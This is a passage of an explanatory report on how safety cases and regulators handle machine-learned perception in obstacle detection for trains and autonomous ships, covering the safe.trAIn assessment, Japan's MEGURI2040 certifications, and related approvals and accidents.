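The team dismissed concept drift, in which the correct answer for the same picture changes, arguing that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. But the task also covers other objects, and the railway operator is supposed to list which objects require a reaction and which do not. The operator may revise these lists. If a network has learned "obstacle" as a single class, a revision would change the correct answer for some pictures.

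### The assessors' verdict

The three TÜV companies assessed the safety case as an exercise. Meller and colleagues report that the companies found the general approach plausible and comprehensible but had reservations about the prototype. Röhrig's report for TÜV Rheinland also calls the method promising but is much more critical of the result. The first tests showed that the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use, and the safety case was not yet convincing in many respects.

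TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system fell short of its required detection range of 600 metres, roughly the distance a train needs to stop from 125 km/h. The company also judged the evidence less mature than that for conventional software.

Röhrig singles out problems with the choice of thresholds, the interpretation of saliency maps, and the number and representativeness of the tests, and suggests that limited resources and data may have caused them. Test data arrived late, which delayed the final safety case and the assessment and extended the project by three months.

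The project used the usual structure of a rail safety case for the system as a whole. Under EN 50129, section 2 of the technical safety report shows that the system works correctly, and section 3 examines what happens when part of it fails. Neither section covers a detector that misses a person even though no component is broken. The partners therefore added a "section 2½" for this kind of behaviour, with particular attention to dangerous errors that testers had found but developers could not correct without risking new ones.

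Developers of conventional software are normally expected to correct a known dangerous fault. Under Section 2½, the assessor accepts that some will remain, and judges whether they are rare enough and whether the rest of the system can handle them. This accurately describes how neural networks behave, but it makes the assessor's decision much harder.

Both TÜV companies expect assessment to depend less on checking conformity with rules and more on individual expert judgement. Röhrig adds that the project's procedure was tailored to this application and does not transfer easily to others. A second applicant could learn from the argument but would have to build its own.

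TÜV Rheinland was a partner in the project and led the work on what the safety case had to demonstrate, so it was not a fully independent assessor. Its criticism is more credible because it had some interest in a favourable result.

### A narrower system and a ship

A safety argument can be long even when the task is restricted. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg et al., 2023) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking in cars and takes up 69 journal pages. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the argument was huge despite the very restricted design domain, and that it was still unclear whether the argument was complete and detailed enough.

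The project's own method would also produce a long argument. Schnitzer and colleagues need a ten-row table to cover three concerns for one component. At that rate, covering all 22 concerns would take about 73 rows for one component and nearly 300 for a system with four learned components. Some rows contain several tests, such as one for each adverse condition. Software can sort the table and update the results, but an assessor still has to decide whether the rows together show that the train is safe.

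A long safety argument is a problem because a reader can check every row and still overlook what is missing. A short argument with one doubtful assumption may be easier to judge than a long one with forty reasonable assumptions. But much of the detail in a long argument is evidence that an assessor would have asked for anyway.

For ships, Barker and colleagues propose a method for producing the evidence about AI in a safety case and illustrate it with a collision avoidance system. They divide the work into acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. For each stage, developers state the desired properties, the methods for achieving and checking them, and the criteria for judging whether those methods were adequate. The required rigour increases with the safety integrity level and the AI's autonomy. A camera-based lookout system that can trigger a turn automatically would therefore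 need stronger evidence than one that only advises the crew.

This approach is close to the German one, but it starts with desirable properties instead of known problems. Barker and colleagues think AMLAS is not tailored enough to the highest levels of assurance and want it supplemented for ships. Their collision avoidance system is an illustration, so we cannot use it to judge whether a real ship would meet the criteria. They report that most trials of autonomous vessels have relied on a separate argument for each vessel, within limited operating conditions.

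### Whether a complete checklist means a safe train

Even if the project had dealt with all 22 concerns, the train could still be unsafe because the list might lack an important one. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists may be incomplete and recommend adding to them for each application.

The TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD reports both note that the project did not examine whether its software tools were suitable for safety-related work. A fault in a tool used to train a neural network can damage the network in ways that are hard to discover. None of the 22 concerns specifically covers training tools, so a team could work through the entire list without checking whether its tools are suitable.

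Railways accept conventional hazard lists, although these cannot be proved complete either. But those lists are based on many decades of accidents and near misses, and nobody has comparable experience with learned obstacle detectors on open track.

Even a complete list of conditions would not be enough, because conditions can combine. Suppose a detector misses 0.8% of people at dusk and 0.9% in rain, so it passes a 1% limit for each condition. If it misses 6% in rain at dusk, it exceeds that limit in conditions the train will meet every autumn. Testing the combination would reveal this, but six conditions produce 15 pairs and 20 groups of three to test.

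Their method supports the claim that developers have managed the known AI-specific problems, but Schnitzer and colleagues accept that it does not estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. The claim that the train misses fewer than 1% of obstacles needs separate evidence, mainly from counting misses in representative encounters.

The two kinds of evidence complement each other, and an applicant who offered only one would leave a large gap. A count can include the effects of an unlisted problem if that problem occurs in the sample. The list helps the team judge whether the sample is good enough, for example by prompting them to check for corner cases and changes over time.

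### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases in general invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They ended up documenting that belief and missed serious hazards that a careful analysis would have found.

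Schnitzer and colleagues' method is open to the same objection. It aims to show that each concern is absent, the developers help to set the thresholds, and measurement and improvement continue until the network meets them. A team under pressure could choose an easy threshold or stop searching for weaknesses once the scores look good. The safe.trAIn partners disclosed their failures, but a research project can publish four open concerns more easily than a manufacturer with a delivery date can.

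One remedy is to include counter-arguments in the safety case. For example, a reviewer might object to the claim that the track detector copes with droplets, because real drops run down the lens while the artificial ones stay still. The team would then have to test with real spray or limit the claim. The robustness example's search for unknown weaknesses has a similar purpose, and it would be more convincing if people outside the development team did it.

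Independent assessment also helps, as the difference in tone between the Siemens and TÜV Rheinland reports suggests. But it depends on assessors who understand neural networks well enough to challenge the developers. As assessment shifts from rules to expert judgement, assessors have fewer fixed requirements to cite when they refuse approval.

Thomas and Conrad recommend stating how uncertain each argument is and using this to guide development. Even if a team is 95% confident that it has dealt with each of 22 concerns, the chance that it has dealt with all of them is only 32% if the doubts are independent. The chance would be higher if the doubts were related, and failing on one concern need not make the train unsafe, but the team could still use the calculation to decide which arguments to strengthen first. The 95% is itself a judgement, and a team biased towards approval will probably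 overestimate it, so the assessor should make a separate estimate before seeing the team's.

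## What has been approved so far, and on what argument

The safe.trAIn partners built a prototype but did not seek approval for it. Other companies have put partly or fully automated ships and trains into regular service, and authorities have had to decide what makes them safe enough. None of the approvals in this table relies on a learned component alone for a high-integrity function.

| Ship or train | Status | Conditions | What the safety claim rests on |
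|---|---|---|---|
| Genbu, container ship, Japan | Government certificate, January 2026; class notation | Coastal route between Kobe and Tokyo | Crew who monitor the system; radar, AIS and cameras |
| Olympia Dream Seto, passenger ferry, Japan | Government certificate, December 2025 | Island route in the Seto Inland Sea | Crew who monitor the system and keep the visual lookout; radar and AIS |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2, vehicle and cargo carrier, Japan | Government certificate, March 2026 | Kushiro to Hitachi, with fishing boats and thick fog | Crew; radar, AIS and cameras |
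| Mikage, container ship, Japan | Government certificate, March 2026 | Kobe to Nagoya | Crew; radar, AIS and cameras |
| Armada 78 03, survey vessel | DNV statement of compliance, 2024 | First phase of moving tasks ashore | People on board with support from shore |
| Yara Birkeland, container ship, Norway | Commercial service from 2022 | Short coastal route | Crew on board when service began |
| Estelle, passenger ferry, Stockholm | Passenger service from 2023 | Short city crossing | Operator on board when service began |
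| Driverless metros | Regular service | Closed track | Barriers, signalling and, in some stations, conventional track sensors |
| AutoHaul, ore trains, Australia | Regular service, approved in 2018 | Mining railway in a remote region | Signalling, protected road crossings and a control centre |
| Hamburg suburban trains | Regular automated running with a driver (GoA2) | Part of an open network | The driver watches the track |
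| Converted Dutch passenger train | Trial in 2025 | No passengers, daylight only | Safety driver |

Genbu comes closest to relying on learned perception. Its navigation system was planned with cameras covering the whole horizon and can steer around other vessels by itself, but officers monitor it.

### Four autonomous ships with crews

The Nippon Foundation, a charity, set up the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to develop ships that need fewer crew, because Japan's coastal shipping companies are short of seafarers. Its second stage includes four ships and two remote centres, one permanent and one that can be towed away from a disaster. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that the last of the four ships passed its government inspection on 25 March 2026. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism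 (MLIT) inspected them under domestic rules that predate the MASS Code by a year. Those rules also allowed it to certify the ferry, whereas the Code covers only cargo ships.

The Nippon Foundation describes the ships as "Level 4", a term from the car industry for driving without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The classification society ClassNK gave Genbu a more cautious label, the notation AUTO-Nav2(All), according to Marine Link's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026). Yamada explains in *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (2026) that the 2 means people monitor the system while it is in use. ClassNK reserves level 3 for ships on which human intervention is basically unnecessary.

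The project's director, Satoru Kuwahara, gives a similar account in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026). The ships can run without anyone on the bridge when conditions permit, but not around the clock. People stay on board and intervene when traffic is heavy or the system becomes less stable.

Each ship goes through two rounds of inspection. After the first, it may sail as an "initial-stage" autonomous ship, with people involved in every task of the navigation system. After the second, it may sail without the developers on board, though still with its crew. The ferry Olympia Dream Seto, which carries up to 500 passengers, completed the second round in December 2025. According to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Licenses Its First Autonomous Navigation Ro-Pax Ferry*, its operator planned to start using the system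 as the crew became more familiar with it. The certificate therefore does not show how many hours the ferry has steered itself.

The remote centres do not replace the lookout either. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026) describes the mobile centre's work during the ferry's demonstration as analysing the weather and monitoring the ship's equipment for abnormalities.

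### How much the cameras do

The four ships differ in how much they rely on cameras. MLIT's comparison of the ships, *実証運航船４隻の比較*, dates from about late 2024 and describes the plan before the companies had installed all the equipment.

| Ship | Gross tonnage | Cameras connected to the navigation system |
|---|---|---|
| Genbu | 7,800 | Whole horizon |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | 11,413 | Whole horizon |
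| Mikage | 749 | Half the horizon |
| Olympia Dream Seto | 942 | None, because people do this job |

Mikage was also due to have cameras covering the whole horizon. They would feed an augmented-reality display but not the planner, the software that works out a course around other vessels. All four ships use radar and AIS.

In this plan, the ferry's planning software gets the positions of other vessels from radar and AIS, and the crew looks out for anything those sensors miss. If the ferry was equipped this way, its approval, the best known in the programme, is not evidence for approving a learned camera lookout.

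Even on Genbu, the plan leaves part of the lookout to people. On all four ships, people identify other vessels' lights, signal shapes and flashing signals, including distress signals, and listen for sound signals and radio calls. This is a substantial part of the lookout, especially at night, when a vessel's coloured lights show roughly which way it is heading. A camera system might detect a fishing boat but not recognise from its lights that it is trawling, which affects who has to give way.

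Another MLIT document, *システムと人の役割分担と労働負荷について*, describes how the system changes a watchkeeper's work. The officer monitors the system instead of looking out and checking the radar. The officer also approves or rejects what the system proposes at each step, rather than analysing the situation, planning a new course and steering it. After a rejection, the officer does the work as on any other ship.

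This arrangement protects against a bad decision that the officer can see on the screen, but if the system has missed a boat, there may be no proposal for the officer to reject.

### What the inspectors tested

Japan's safety standard requires an autonomous navigation system to recognise the terrain and traffic around the ship, avoid collisions and grounding, follow its route and hand over smoothly to the crew. MLIT's summary of the standard and the inspection method, *自動運航船の安全基準及び検査方法*, says the standard contains no detailed performance figures because the technology is not yet well enough established and will develop further, and because the international rules were still under discussion.

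The inspection has four steps, covering the design, the equipment before installation, the equipment on board, and operation at sea. Collision avoidance gets the most thorough test. Midorikawa (2026), in *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, lists four sets of simulated scenarios:

- 84 basic encounters in open water, 17 with one other vessel and 67 with two
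- practical situations, such as passing fishing boats, navigating near shallows or meeting a vessel that moves unexpectedly
- encounters in the waters where the ship will sail
- situations derived from past accidents

The applicant runs the simulations, has experts evaluate the results and submits their evaluation to the ship inspector. ClassNK uses measures such as the closest distance between the vessels and how fast the bearing changes, along with the judgement of captains who know the area.

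These scenarios test how the planner responds to a vessel whose position it already has. They can show that a ship turns too late or turns towards a third vessel. They are a much weaker test of whether the cameras would have detected the other vessels. According to Yamada, the encounters for actual waters come from past AIS and radar tracking data. A wooden boat with no transponder and a weak radar echo may be missing from both records, so developers would have to add such boats themselves.

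Midorikawa briefly describes a separate check for perception. The applicant has to convince the inspector, by simulation or with the actual equipment, that the system continuously monitors the information it needs and makes it available to the crew in time. The check also covers whether the system recognises the limits of its operational design domain and whether fallback and override work.

For route-following, by contrast, inspectors check that the ship's deviation from its planned track and speed stays within a numerical limit for each type of manoeuvre. Engineers know what a ten-metre deviation means for a ship in a channel, but they have no similarly accepted figure for how many small boats a camera may miss.

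In March 2025, a member of the working group on the rules asked whether inspectors would test a system's ability to monitor floating objects and visibility. The ministry replied that inspectors would test the detection of floating objects if that was one of the system's functions, but would do no functional check if people were to look out for them instead (MLIT, *第4回安全基準・検査WG（議事概要）*, 2025).

This division of work is sensible, because equipment need not be tested for a task it does not perform. But it also lets a developer who doubts its detector leave the difficult objects to the crew and still obtain a certificate for an autonomous ship.

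Participants at the same meeting discussed how to show that an autonomous ship is as safe as a conventional one. The MASS Code uses the same comparison. The ministry proposed a risk assessment by a panel that might include users, developers, inspection bodies, academics and insurers. Japan's National Maritime Research Institute considered numerical estimates important, but thought it was more important to confirm the safety measures and then quantify the remaining risks one by one. One participant warned that the choice of experts was critical, because there had been doubts about the quality of the experts in some earlier assessments.

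The public evidence for Genbu consists of tests of the planner, checks of equipment and functions, a risk assessment and the presence of a crew. It does not include the cameras' miss rate by type of boat, distance and light. The developers may have measured this, but the safety standard does not require a particular value.

### Remote support, small craft and camera aids

Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, is moving work from its survey vessels to shore. In September 2024, DNV gave it a statement of compliance with guideline CG-0264. Ships Monthly's *Ocean Infinity’s remotely supported offshore survey vessels* reports that the statement was issued for Armada 78 03, the first vessel to complete the upgrade and verification, and that the next two were still in final testing at the time. However, a DNV manager quoted in ECO Magazine's *Ocean Infinity Receives Industry-First DNV Approval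 for Its Remote Vessel Operations* calls the statement fleet-wide.

DNV assessed a "remotely supported" operation, in which the company could begin to move marine tasks ashore. The safety claim therefore rests on people on board and ashore, and on the connection between them. Singapore's maritime authority acknowledged the achievement, but this was not approval of an uncrewed ship. According to DNV's *SMM 2024* (2024), the industry had no regulatory scheme at the time, so DNV was developing its own guidelines and notations.

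DNV has verified other concepts for autonomous and remotely operated vessels, from 7-metre craft to 78-metre ships, some of them uncrewed. A small uncrewed boat can be acceptable without a very reliable lookout if it is slow, light and confined to quiet waters, because a collision would do limited damage. That argument does not apply to a loaded container ship or a ferry with 500 passengers.

Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship, is perhaps the best-known autonomous cargo ship. When it entered commercial service in Norway in 2022, it sailed with a crew while its developers prepared the autonomous functions. The small ferry Estelle began carrying passengers in Stockholm with an operator on board. Regular service with a crew or operator shows that the ships are useful and gives developers a lot of data, but it doesn't show that an authority would approve them without one.

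Other products use learned perception to advise the officer. In April 2026, Lloyd's Register (2026) reported a live trial of an Orca AI navigation system on a feeder container ship during a five-day voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta. The classification society examined how well the system's computer vision detected objects and how the system could support human decisions in congested waters and poor visibility.

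A trial on a working ship is more informative than scores on selected pictures, but five days are too short to establish a low miss rate. If the ship met one vessel an hour, it would have had 120 encounters. Even if these were independent and the system missed none, the trial would support only a claim that it misses fewer than about 2.5% of vessels. This matters less for an aid than for an automated lookout, because the officer remains responsible for looking out. A type approval for such an aid would not establish that it could replace the officer.

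On an NYK car carrier due for completion in March 2026, machine-learned perception can influence the rudder as well as a display. The ship's system, developed under MEGURI2040, combines AI image recognition with automatic analysis of radar targets, plans a course around other vessels and steers the ship along it. The crew supervises and can switch to manual control immediately. NYK presents the system as support for the watchkeeper and planned to test it on commercial voyages.

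### Trains without a driver

Railways have approved far more driverless operation than shipping has, but mostly by keeping obstacles away from the train. Metros do much of this with platform doors and fences. In Nuremberg, however, an automatic system detects obstacles on the track at platforms, with no driver as backup.

Detecting obstacles with a fixed sensor is much easier than detecting them from a moving train. The sensor always observes the same stretch of empty track and only has to detect that something has entered it, not recognise a person against a changing background. Engineers can therefore use conventional sensors and assess them by established methods.

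Outside metros, the mining company Rio Tinto uses a system called AutoHaul to run iron ore trains in Western Australia. The trains are about 2.4 kilometres long and have nobody on board. Controllers supervise them from Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away. The Australian rail safety regulator approved the system in 2018.

AutoHaul shows that a driverless train can run long distances on a railway that is not completely fenced. But it runs in a sparsely populated region, on the company's own railway, with cameras and upgraded protection at public road crossings. The protection has to be at the crossings because a loaded ore train needs more than a kilometre to stop. A camera on the locomotive could do little about a vehicle that drives onto a crossing just ahead, even if its software recognised the vehicle perfectly.

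In Hamburg, suburban trains drive themselves on part of an ordinary network, but the driver stays in the cab and watches the track, so the system is only Grade of Automation 2 (GoA2).

The projects that do test learned detectors on open track avoid depending on them. The Dutch train had a safety driver. On Germany's Class 430 train, the detector only runs in the background and cannot brake the train, so nobody has to decide whether it is good enough to control the brakes.

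### What investigators have found

The accidents with automated vehicles described below provide little direct evidence about learned perception on ships and trains. In 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit a buffer stop, injuring more than a dozen people. The accident did not involve a camera or neural network. Japanese investigators found that a broken wire had prevented the command to change direction from reaching the motor controls, so the motors kept their previous direction. The train had no way of detecting the error soon enough to prevent the collision.

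In May 2024, a loaded AutoHaul train ran into broken-down wagons standing on the line. Because the train needs a long distance to stop, the main protection against such a collision has to be accurate information about where other vehicles are, long before a camera could see them. A railway without learned perception therefore depends heavily on the measures it uses instead.

The most thoroughly documented case of perception and human supervision failing together is a road accident in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. The person behind the wheel, who was there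 to intervene, was looking at a phone.

The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The detector did produce a detection of the woman, so the usual measure would not count her as missed. Testing the planner with correctly labelled pedestrians would not have revealed the problem either, because the error arose where perception passes its results to the planner.

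A crew is a real safeguard, but its reliability is also an assumption that needs evidence, because people make perception errors even without automation. In November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS at night. Norwegian investigators found that the frigate's bridge team had mistaken the tanker for a stationary object near the shore. The tanker's bright deck lights had made its navigation lights hard to distinguish. Identifying lights is one of the tasks that the plan for the four Japanese ships leaves entirely to people.

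### Small steps or an unanswered question

These approvals can be read as a sign that regulators have found a workable path. Japan first certified its ships with people involved in every task, then allowed them to sail without the developers, and could later permit smaller crews. Owners and masters must promptly report defects in the navigation system. When members of the ministry's study group asked in June 2025 about stopping the project or adding crew if safety problems arose, the ministry promised to monitor operations and take suitable measures, according to MLIT's *第５回自動運航船検討会（議事概要）* (2025).

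The same caution applies to emergencies, where a gradual approach should include testing a smaller crew before introducing it. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a test of how six people would fight a fire on Genbu, which currently sails with eight or nine. The ministry was also studying how the system changes the crew's workload and scheduled an interim report for August 2026 (MLIT, *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します*, 2026). It aims for full commercial operation by about 2030.

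The other reading is that regulators have not yet addressed how often a learned detector may miss something. They have approved planners, remote support and automatic steering, and relied on people or conventional equipment to deal with what the detector misses. More approvals of this kind would not establish an acceptable miss rate.

The second reading describes the learned component more accurately, although the first is right about the rest of the ship. Gradual approval has produced real ships, inspection methods and operating experience, and regulators can't reasonably be expected to settle every question before the first voyage. But operating experience shows how well the perception system works only if someone measures its performance. If each ship met a small boat without lights once every 500 hours, as in the earlier example, four ships sailing continuously would need more than four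 years to collect 299 such encounters, and somebody would have to record which boats the cameras missed.

Regulators may also give the detector credit without explicitly deciding to. Kuwahara explains that a coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally has six watchkeepers, working in pairs. If the system replaced one person in each pair, three would be enough. Kuwahara also suggests that, with help from the system and from shore, seafarers with an entry-level licence might operate ships that now require a higher one.

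Leaving one officer on the bridge would mean replacing the second watchkeeper with the navigation system, even though it would look like another small step. If, for illustration, two people each miss 2% of small boats and their errors are independent, both miss 0.04%. Replacing one of them with a detector that misses 20% raises the combined figure to 0.4%, ten times as high. In practice, a second watchkeeper may have other duties or overlook the same boats as the first, and a good detector could do better than a tired person. The change is safe only if the detector provides at least as much protection as the person it replaces, and showing this requires measuring both.

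The best time to do that is while both watchkeepers are still on board and can log boats independently of the cameras.
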